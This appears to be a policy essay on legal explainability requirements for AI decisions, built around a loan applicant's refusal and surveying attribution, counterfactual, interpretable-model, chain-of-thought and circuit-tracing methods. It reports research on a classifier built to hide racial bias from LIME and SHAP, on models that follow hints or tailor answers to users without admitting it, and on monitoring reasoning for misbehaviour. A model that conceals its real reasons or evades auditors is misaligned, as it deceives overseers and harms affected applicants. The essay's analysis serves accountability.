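| "Procedure and principles actually applied" (CJEU) | Largely. A network applies the same arithmetic to everyone and has no stated principles |
| How a change in the data would have changed the result (CJEU) | No. The bank can alter the data and run the model again |
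| Interpreting the output (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | No. Knowing what the number means and how reliable it is may be enough |
| "Main elements of the decision" (AI Act, Article 86) | Only if the person deciding simply followed the system |
| Specific principal reasons (Regulation B) | Partly. It assumes that each factor has its own share of the result |

In Anna's table, the 12 points she lost for her debts do not depend on her savings or her job. In a neural network, the effect of a debt depends on the rest of the file, so there is no fixed number of points to report. The bank has to choose a method for dividing the result among the factors, and different methods can give different main reasons. Telling Anna which of her data the bank used may not help either, because a network that takes 200 inputs may have used all of them.

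The bank can test how changed data would affect the result with any model it can run, so this is the easiest of these requirements to meet with a network. The answer may be hard to defend, though. Nobody would design a points table that deducted points for extra savings, but a network can learn such a pattern from odd cases in its training data. The bank might then find that it would have lent to Anna if she had saved slightly less. That explanation would be accurate but absurd, and the bank could either send it to her or fix the model.

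## How well can a neural network's decision be explained?

A bank that refuses Anna because of a neural network's score has no points table showing the reasons. It can run a second program to analyse the score afterwards, which gives a post hoc explanation, or replace the network with a model small enough to read. If it uses a language model, it can prompt that model to explain its output. All of these methods produce plausible explanations, so the important test is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. The most faithful explanations so far are those that someone can check by rerunning the model or reading all of it. The others are more useful for raising suspicions about a decision than for confirming or ruling them out.

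### Dividing the result among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a result. The best-known method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program starts from a baseline, such as a typical applicant. It switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values and records how far the output moves at each step. Because the order affects the result, it averages over every possible order:

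φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

A model with two inputs might compute f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and x₂ is 1 if her debts are high. An output of 1 means refusal, so the model refuses her only if both are true. She has both problems, so her input is (1,1).

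| Baseline | Order of switching | Change due to missed payment | Change due to high debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Missed payment first | 0 | 1 |
| (0,0) | High debts first | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | Missed payment first | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | High debts first | 1 | 0 |

The baseline (0,0) compares her with somebody who has neither problem, and each input averages one half. If the baseline is (0,1), she is compared with somebody who also has high debts, so the decision is attributed entirely to the missed payment. Both answers are correct for the comparison being made.

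An assessor therefore can't interpret an attribution without knowing the baseline, and should ask who chose it. An input always gets an attribution of zero if the applicant and the baseline have the same value for it. If a bank explains why it refused a woman's application by comparing her with other women, her sex will get an attribution of zero even if the model lowers every woman's score. SHAP programs usually average over many baselines drawn from the training data. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but somebody still decides whether to draw them from all applicants or only from successful ones.

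Exact calculation is also infeasible for large models. A network with 200 inputs has about 10^60 groups of inputs, so programs test a sample of them, and two runs on the same file can give different shares. Many of the files the programs test describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in her present job, because the programs mix one person's values with another's.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest provider could exploit this. LIME is another attribution method, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered files. The researchers built a classifier that discriminated by race on real files but switched to a harmless rule when a file looked artificial. This hid the use of race almost completely in LIME's explanations and somewhat less reliably in SHAP's. An assessor who relied on either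 method could have passed a model that discriminated by race when deciding real applications.

### Heat maps and the tests they failed

For images, attribution is usually shown as a saliency map, which colours the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Another method, integrated gradients, averages each pixel's gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. For x₁ × x₂, it gives the same answers as Shapley's formula. The baseline is often a black image, in which case completely black pixels get no credit, a problem for software that looks for dark moles.

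Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two checks for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing sensible to learn. A faithful map should change a great deal in both cases. Maps made from plain gradients did, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map after they had randomised the network's upper layers. It mostly traced the edges of objects, which look convincing to a person whatever the network has learned.

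The methods also contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six of them on four data sets and found that they often differed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input counted for or against the decision. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work, and many dealt with them by choosing a favourite method. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues suggest using several methods together because few offer any guarantee of correctness. But they concede that there is no established way to resolve disagreements, and that methods which agree can all be wrong.

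### Why an attribution is not advice

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that part of the trouble comes from the methods themselves, not from poor programming. Their proof covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

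The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose a model scores applicants on savings alone, giving 40 points for no savings and 50 for savings worth two months' income. With no savings as the baseline, completeness requires that an applicant with two months' income saved be given a share of +10 for savings. That share would be the same whether the score at three months' income was 60 or 45, so the applicant can't tell from it whether to save more.

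The theorem extends this to models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. No rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at how the output changes near a particular applicant. Raising an input with a positive share may not raise the output, and an input with a share of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an example of the second error in a published study of clinical trials, which treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results.

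This is a worst-case result, and attributions are reliable for simple models such as linear ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and running the model many times.

### Searching for the change that would have mattered

Counterfactual explanations do something close to that. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had doubted that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, proposed them with Chris Russell as a way to help people without revealing the model. A program searches for an altered file x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

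λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, y, and the second measures how far the new file is from the real one, x. Raising λ gives more weight to reaching y.

Suppose the network estimates an applicant's chance of default at 31 per cent and the bank's limit is 25. The program finds two altered versions of her file that reach 25 per cent, one with monthly repayments 150 euros lower and one with 14 more months in her job. It recommends the nearer one, measuring each change against how much applicants typically differ. If repayments typically vary by 300 euros and time in a job by five years, the first change is half the typical difference and the second is less than a quarter, so the program recommends waiting. If the bank had measured distance by how long each change takes, the program might have recommended paying off a small loan. The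 distance formula therefore has much the same role as the baseline in an attribution, and someone at the bank has to choose it.

Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running it on the altered file. But the applicant's real circumstances may not change in the way the file did. If she changes jobs to earn more, her time in the job starts again from zero, while the altered file left it unchanged. If the bank retrains the network before she returns, the new version may not give the promised result. Fresz and colleagues also doubt that a counterfactual alone is enough for someone who, like Anna, may want to contest a decision. They would add feature attribution, which would bring back the problems with baselines.

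An assessor can directly test whether a model uses sex by changing only the recorded sex on 10,000 real files and counting the decisions that change. This test would miss a model that penalises career breaks, which are more common among women, so the assessor would have to test for that separately.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that nobody should use post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do. An explanation that matched the network in every case would be as complicated as the network, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If a bank trains a small readable model to imitate its network and the two agree on 90 per cent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 per cent. No applicant can tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

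Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that American courts use to predict who will be arrested again. Her group's program found a list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it in seconds.

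Readable models can also expose faults in the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospitals' records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, but if a hospital had used the model to send low-risk patients home, some asthmatic patients could have died. The doctors could see the term and remove it. The model was also at least as accurate as a random forest, a standard method whose models are too complex to read. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 86 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for the random forest.

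All this evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and previous offences, and lenders use the same kind of data. Explainable models lose more accuracy on photographs. Rudin's group built an image classifier that explains each answer by showing similar patches from training pictures ("this beak looks like that beak"), and it was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks it was based on. Other researchers then found that patches the classifier treated as similar could look quite different to people.

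No interpretable language model is as capable as a conventional one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes several designs meant to be transparent from the start, including language models in which most weights are zero. Companies still deploy conventional networks, so Barez and colleagues expect post hoc analysis to remain important in the medium term.

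### A language model's stated reasons

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A bank that used one to read loan applications could copy those steps into its letters to applicants. The steps are the most readable explanation any neural network offers. Researchers test them by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a note that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

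Early tests covered only a few models, but Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answer, models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. They were least likely to acknowledge a hint, at 35.5 per cent, when it was an answer they had supposedly given before. Training method and model family predicted these rates better than model size did. The rates also depend on the method of classification, since three methods applied to the same transcripts gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

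Customers usually see only the final answer, which is less likely than the reasoning to mention a hint the model followed. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
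| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Word searches miss paraphrases, and they count a word like "source" even when it has nothing to do with the hint. But these errors can hardly explain a hundredfold difference between the second and third rows. Many leading commercial models now show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so a bank that rents one may never see the part that contains the admission.

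Tests that put hints in exam questions differ greatly from real use, where a model may itself search a customer's emails or records. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) tested 15 models on questions that divide people, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. Each model received a clue about the user's views, either in the user's message or in the results of a tool such as an email search. Some clues stated the user's preference outright, while others left the model to infer it. Answers followed the preference about half the time. For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to mention the decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less likely when the model had to infer the preference than when the clue stated it.

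Telling the models to name the source of everything they used didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. Gema and colleagues also had a second AI model read the transcripts to detect tailoring. Given one transcript with tailoring and one without, it ranked them correctly 71 to 73 per cent of the time. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer added at most two percentage points, and nothing measurable when the clue came from a tool.

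Reasoning can also mislead readers about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each step, let it continue 50 times from there, and counted how often it still reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The two passages look equally important, but the first didn't change the model's chance of reaching that answer, while in the second it found a sign error and the chance rose from 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models, asked to pick out the steps that mattered, did better than a simple guess but fell well short of what the data allowed. Du and colleagues tested only small models, with up to 8 billion weights.

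Stated reasoning still has some value. Reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, though "far from perfect", according to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This is compatible with the small benefit Gema and colleagues found if some misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming test, requires planning, which the model does in writing, while leaning towards a user's opinion requires none. An investigator has an excellent lead if a lending model's reasoning mentions an applicant's surname as a ground for suspicion, but the surname may have influenced the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

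### Tracing the mechanism

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had done so. Its answer described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That is an accurate description of how people add, but when the researchers examined the model's internal signals, they found that it had instead used two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit.

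They found this with circuit tracing, a method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers first train a replacement model, in which more interpretable parts imitate parts of the original. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes how these parts break the original's signals into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to Texas, or to sums that end in 5. The researchers then run one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. *WASD* (2026) explains that this produces a graph from the prompt to the output, which lets people study just a small fraction of the network.

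The last step is to test the graph on the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude appeared to activate features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows that changing the supposed cause changes the result. But the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

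The weak point is the replacement model, which may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack ones that it has, because two networks can give the same outputs by different methods. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers who find no mechanism of deception in the replacement can't conclude that the original has none. Likewise, a certifier who found no use of ethnicity in the replacement couldn't conclude that the original ignores it.

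The scores that researchers use to choose between explanations can be misleading. One kind of explanation is a circuit, a set of connections thought to perform a task within the network. Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping it intact, replacing the signals everywhere else, and measuring how closely the outputs match those of the full network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic search methods found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard score was worse at reproducing the full network's answers to new prompts.

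Geng and colleagues think that the replaced signals are partly responsible, because they give the circuit inputs that it would never get in normal use. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 of the wrongly ranked pairs, 96 were then ranked correctly. The choice of replacement also strongly affects the rankings. In one task, the network had to complete a range of years with a later year. The score misranked 4.4 per cent of a set of deliberately altered circuits when the replacement signals came from other prompts, but 53.4 per cent, worse than chance, when they were zeros.

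Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. They also consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. This approach is advancing quickly, and it is the only one of these that could eventually show why a large network behaves as it does. For now, a certifier could treat a traced mechanism as a hypothesis to test.

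### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An imperfect explanation could still help a loan officer notice bad scores, but the evidence for this is mixed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the model as a simple formula with every weight displayed, which is a perfectly faithful explanation, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the formula were no better at following the model when it was useful, and they were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

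A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people often did no better with an explanation than with the AI's prediction alone. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more without making their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, and made the time they took less predictable.

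Explanations can help when they contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive text, a task most people are bad at. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because almost none added information the readers lacked. Similarly, an explanation that cites "high debts" adds nothing for a loan officer whose file already plainly shows them.

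### Which explanation for which purpose?

| Method | As a reason for a customer | For an engineer looking for faults | As evidence in certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Weak, since the baseline can change the main reason | Good for finding suspicious inputs | Weak on its own |
| Counterfactuals | Good on what would have changed the result, but incomplete | Good near the decision threshold | Good as a test across many files |
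| Readable model | Strong if it is small | Strong | Strong on what the model does |
| Stated reasoning | Weak | A useful source of leads | Can reveal a fault but not rule one out |
| Traced mechanisms | Too technical | Promising, but slow and partial | Not yet |

Engineers can tolerate the most error in an explanation because they can follow up a false lead and drop it. When the pneumonia network had learned to recognise hospitals, heat maps highlighted the corners of the X-rays, where technicians place metal markers that differ between hospitals. An engineer can cover the markers, run the network again and find out within minutes whether it relies on them, so errors elsewhere in the heat map hardly matter. A customer cannot run that test, so she needs an explanation that somebody else has already checked.

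Certification is harder because the certifier mainly wants to show that a fault is absent, such as discrimination or a dangerous response to fog. A post hoc explanation covers only one decision, or a simplified copy of the model, so it can miss a fault that lies elsewhere. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises interviews with 15 experts on explanation methods and certification. The experts found the methods useful for detecting errors such as bias, but didn't think the methods could settle whether a model is safe to use. They had more hope for formal verification and for models designed to be transparent.

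A readable model comes closest to what a certifier needs because it has no hidden part, but reading it only shows what it does. Anyone who reads the rule list for predicting arrests can see that it treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman, but a court or legislator still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

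## How could explainability requirements change?

European law entitles Anna to an explanation that helps her contest a refusal, but nobody can yet give a fully faithful account of how a large neural network reached its decision. Legislators could restrict such networks or require something other than such an account. Each of the four main proposals suits some decisions and fails for others, which is a good reason to vary the requirement with the audience and the risk. Aviation guidance already does this, but it lacks a way to test whether an explanation is true. Such a test looks feasible for a decision like Anna's.

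### Use only models that people can read

In 2019 Rudin suggested that governments could forbid a black box, meaning a model nobody can read, wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would allow the black box but require its provider to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Rudin argues that people should be able to check decisions that affect their liberty or livelihood, and that post hoc explanations don't let them because some are wrong and nobody can tell which. She also argues that for most such decisions, a readable model predicts about as well as a black box.

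The third premise is the most vulnerable, since it holds better for tables of data than for images. If a network finds 94 of every 100 cancers in a set of scans and the best readable model finds 90, excluding the network means missing four more cancers in every 100. Rudin could reply that her rule would allow the network here, because the readable model does worse. But a company that sells a secret model has little reason to search hard for a readable one that performs as well. Somebody else would have to run the comparison and decide whether two models half a percentage point apart count as equal.

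According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable for uses such as aircraft and air traffic control and wants humans to remain the only decision-makers.

Such arguments often treat rule-based software as the benchmark. Klüver and colleagues quantified the comparison by scoring four kinds of software against requirements for safety-critical machinery.

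| Kind of software | Score for explanation |
|---|---|
| Rule-based algorithm | 1.0 |
| Simple, deterministic neural network with built-in explanation | 1.0 |
| Deep learning with the beginnings of explanation | 0.4 |
| Deep learning without explanation | 0.0 |

These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out subjective influence because they did not consult a broad group of experts. Their own network is of the type in the second row. The first row also ignores size, so a program with ten thousand interacting rules would presumably score as high as one with ten. Still, the table supports one of Rudin's points, that what matters is whether people can read a model, not whether it is a neural network.

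### Accept proof that the system works

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that regulators should prioritize careful evidence of accuracy over explanation. He drew on medicine, where doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered its mechanism. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasoning that these heartbeats can precede sudden death. In a later trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

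Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on the weaknesses of explanation methods. A heat map on an X-ray shows which area affected the output, but not which feature of that area mattered. The doctor has to infer the reason, and will tend to assume a sensible one even if the network relied on something irrelevant. Ghassemi and her colleagues wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation, and saw explanation methods mainly as tools for developers and auditors.

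Performance evidence works less well outside medicine. A drug trial shows who recovered, but a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a random few of them, many of whom would default. An accurate model can also be unlawful. For example, if people returning from parental leave default slightly more often, a model becomes more accurate by giving them lower scores. Supporters of performance evidence can partly answer this objection by calling for separate results for each group.

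Performance requirements alone will not help Anna, a loan applicant, if the missed payment in her file is a billing error. The error will distort even an excellent model's assessment of her, and only an explanation can show her what to dispute. Performance is therefore not enough for a loan, but it should be the main requirement for an insulin pump, because anyone can measure the pump's effect on blood glucose.

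### Ask no more than we ask of people

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in 2019 that many demands for transparency hold AI to a double standard. People can't observe how their own brains reach a decision, and the reasons they give afterwards are often inaccurate. Society still accepts the stated reasons of judges and officials without examining their brains. In their view, it should therefore ask AI for the same sort of practical reasons rather than an account of its inner workings.

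There is good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features of the face they had rejected.

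Jocelyn Maclure replied in 2021 that the argument compares a lone brain with a lone network, but people make important decisions within institutions. A judge has to publish reasons, lawyers attack them, and an appeal court can overturn the result. These checks work even if the judge's account of her own thinking is wrong, because the court asks whether the stated reasons justify the decision. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defended a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations, such as automated transport.

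Zerilli's side could answer that a bank can put an algorithm inside the same institutions by letting applicants appeal to a person who must give reasons. That seems right, and it makes the comparison with humans a better argument for appeals than against testing. A model also differs from a loan officer in ways that justify stricter requirements. One officer's prejudice may affect a few hundred applicants a year, while bias in a model affects everyone who applies. A bank can also rerun a model overnight on 10,000 files with only the applicant's sex changed, which it couldn't ask an officer to do.

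### Certify the algorithm once

Gryz and Rojszczak (2021), in *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals*, doubt that ordinary people could use a full explanation. Their example, from one of their earlier projects, is a song recommender for the streaming service KKBOX. It averaged the predictions of five models and included a forest of more than 1,000 decision trees. The designers had derived most of its 185 inputs from the raw data, so an accurate explanation would have to mention quantities that don't appear in those data.

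Gryz and Rojszczak propose that an outside body certify the system's design and testing, and confirm statistically that its decisions are reliable. Certification could be voluntary. To encourage it, the law would presume that a certified system's decisions are correct. Someone who disagreed with a decision could still go to court, but would have to prove that the system had malfunctioned. They would keep the right to explanation by giving people a simple description of how the system works in general, taken from its certification documents.

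The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that companies must explain the procedure they actually applied, so a general description is probably no longer enough. The presumption is a bigger problem. If a certified model is right about 95 per cent of the loan applicants it refuses, then 500 of every 10,000 refused applicants should have had the loan. None of them could prove a malfunction, because the system performed exactly as certified.

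Gryz and Rojszczak themselves raise a related objection, that a person can't learn from statistics why she got this result and not the one she expected. They also consider event logging as an alternative, which would record the key parameters behind each decision, much as a flight recorder does. A financial supervisor could store the records of credit scoring systems and see more of them than the applicant could. They concede that logging is poorly suited to deep neural networks, which contain no readable reasons to record.

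But a log can be useful even if it doesn't record reasons. If the bank keeps Anna's file and the exact version of the model that scored it, an investigator can rerun the decision with one entry changed. Certification could then create a presumption that the model is generally sound, while the bank would still have to justify what it did with her file.

### Pilots, engineers and investigators

In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance that separates explanations by audience. One set of objectives covers explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and the other covers explanations for people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

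For the first group, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should identify who needs explanations and what expertise they have. The explanations should help detect remaining bias and unintended behaviour. The system should also indicate how confident it is in each output, and monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed. It must record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. If this data is stored on board, the memory must be crash-resistant.

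For operators, the need depends on how much authority the system has.

| Level | Example | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Display that highlights nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing interface rules |
| 1B | Assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to support the pilot's own decision |
| 2A | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what it has decided or done |
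| 2B | Virtual co-pilot in a single-pilot aircraft | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
| 3A | Drones that one person on the ground supervises | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no operator |

Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level, including the last. The requirements for these explanations become stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious.

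EASA also covers the timing and length of explanations. A system that can lower the undercarriage automatically should alert the crew beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency the explanation should be short or come afterwards, and a novice may need more detail than an experienced pilot. An explanation counts as relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the decision was appropriate. This is a better criterion than whether the recipient likes or trusts the explanation, because a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust in the system.

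Another objective, EXP-17, requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not this one. For methods, it refers engineers to the survey by Cima and colleagues, which includes heat maps. Some kinds of heat map barely change when researchers randomise part of the network. An applicant could therefore use a listed method, present the result clearly and still mislead the pilot.

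The guidance isn't binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and a second proposal is to link them to existing aviation rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to advanced automation, and comments are due by 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) again said that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

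### Can anyone measure an explanation?

People who develop and certify AI systems mostly doubt it. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) gives the full report of the interviews that *AI Certification* later summarised ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The researchers recruited the 15 experts through their own networks and interviewed them between January and March 2024. All came from or lived permanently in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The sample is small and not representative, but each participant had worked on explanation methods or certification, and few people know both fields.

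Almost all of them thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least not without user studies. They disagreed about the role of explanation methods in certification. Some expected these methods to have little influence, because accuracy thresholds already serve part of the same purpose and explanations of complex systems become too complicated to help. Others, especially those who had found faults in these methods, wanted them to count as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

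Developers often chose methods for convenience. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew the criticisms of it and were sceptical of its results. Projects failed when the intended audience couldn't understand the explanations or had no time to study them. Three participants complained that researchers assume people always want a complete explanation, while doctors, for instance, usually want one only in particular cases.

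Two participants identified a problem for certifiers, who currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements and assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation method can produce false evidence even when the manufacturer is honest. Either manufacturers must guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible at present, or certifiers must learn to examine how the explanations were made. In the later summary, Fresz and colleagues expect certification to rest mainly on analysing how developers build a system.

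The people who would have to apply a standard disagree along the same lines as the philosophers. One participant wanted a debate about judging AI by its overall effects, so that a driverless car would be acceptable if it reduced deaths and injuries, which is close to London's position. Another thought that AI already faces stricter demands than any human could meet, as Zerilli and his co-authors argue.

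### What the standards cover

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, describes the explanations that different groups may want and the methods that might provide them at each stage of a system's life. Because it gives guidance, a provider can use it to choose a method but not to prove that an explanation is correct.

In the EU, the first part of the draft trustworthiness framework covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European committee has also been working on ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information a provider can disclose about a system. A shared classification makes products easier to compare, but a provider can fill in every heading and still give a customer the wrong reason for a decision.

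The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 comes closer to a test. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing whether a learned model's decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts, and developers can make this a pass-or-fail condition. For the pneumonia network, the condition might be that covering the hospitals' metal markers must not change the diagnosis. This is easy to check because it tests one specific claim about the network.

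Two of the interviewees doubted that standards bodies should set explainability requirements, because what explanation people are owed is a social question more than a technical one. That is a good argument for letting legislators decide who an explanation is for and what question it should answer, though engineers can still write the test.

### A requirement that an assessor could check

The draft below combines these ideas and is not the text of any law or standard. It applies to a loan refused by a neural network, and its thresholds are only illustrations.

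| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Audience | A refused applicant with no training in statistics |
| Question answered | Which entries in my file led to the refusal, and what change would have reversed it? |
| Faithfulness test | The bank reruns the model with each entry changed to a fixed reference value. No entry left out of the letter may lower the estimated risk by more than one that the letter names. Any change that the letter describes as sufficient must produce an approval |
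| Usefulness test | People similar to the bank's applicants find a planted error in a file more often with the letter than without it |
| Fallback | If the letter fails the faithfulness test, a loan officer decides again without seeing the score and gives written reasons |

Suppose the network estimates Anna's chance of default at 34 per cent, and the bank refuses applicants above 25 per cent. An attribution program drafts a letter giving her debt repayments and short time in her job as the reasons for refusal. The bank then reruns the model, using typical values for approved applicants as the reference.

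| Change to Anna's file | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| No missed payment | 24% |
| Repayments at 25% of income, not 35% | 28% |
| Four years in her job, not 18 months | 32% |
| Savings worth four months' income, not two | 33% |

The letter fails because it leaves out the missed payment, which raises the applicant's estimated risk by 10 percentage points, and names her time in the job, which raises it by only 2. A corrected letter would list the missed payment first and her repayments second, and say that the bank would have lent to her without the missed payment. She would then know which entry to dispute if the phone company had made a mistake.

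Changing one entry at a time isn't always enough, because an applicant may have two problems that would each lead to a refusal, and removing only one then has little effect. The bank should therefore also change entries in pairs. With 200 inputs there are 19,900 pairs, which a small network can process quickly. If no single or paired change brings the risk below the limit, the bank can name the entries with the largest effects but must not promise that changing them would be enough.

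An assessor doesn't need to check every letter. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen letters all pass, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail. This requires the bank to keep each file and each version of the model. The assessor should also choose the reference values, and do so after the bank submits the model, because a bank that knew them could pick a model that behaves well only at those points.

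The usefulness test does not need many people. If 60 per cent of them find the planted error without the letter and the bank expects 80 per cent to find it with the letter, about 80 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Asking people whether the letter was clear or convincing would be cheaper, but they might also find a false explanation clear and convincing.

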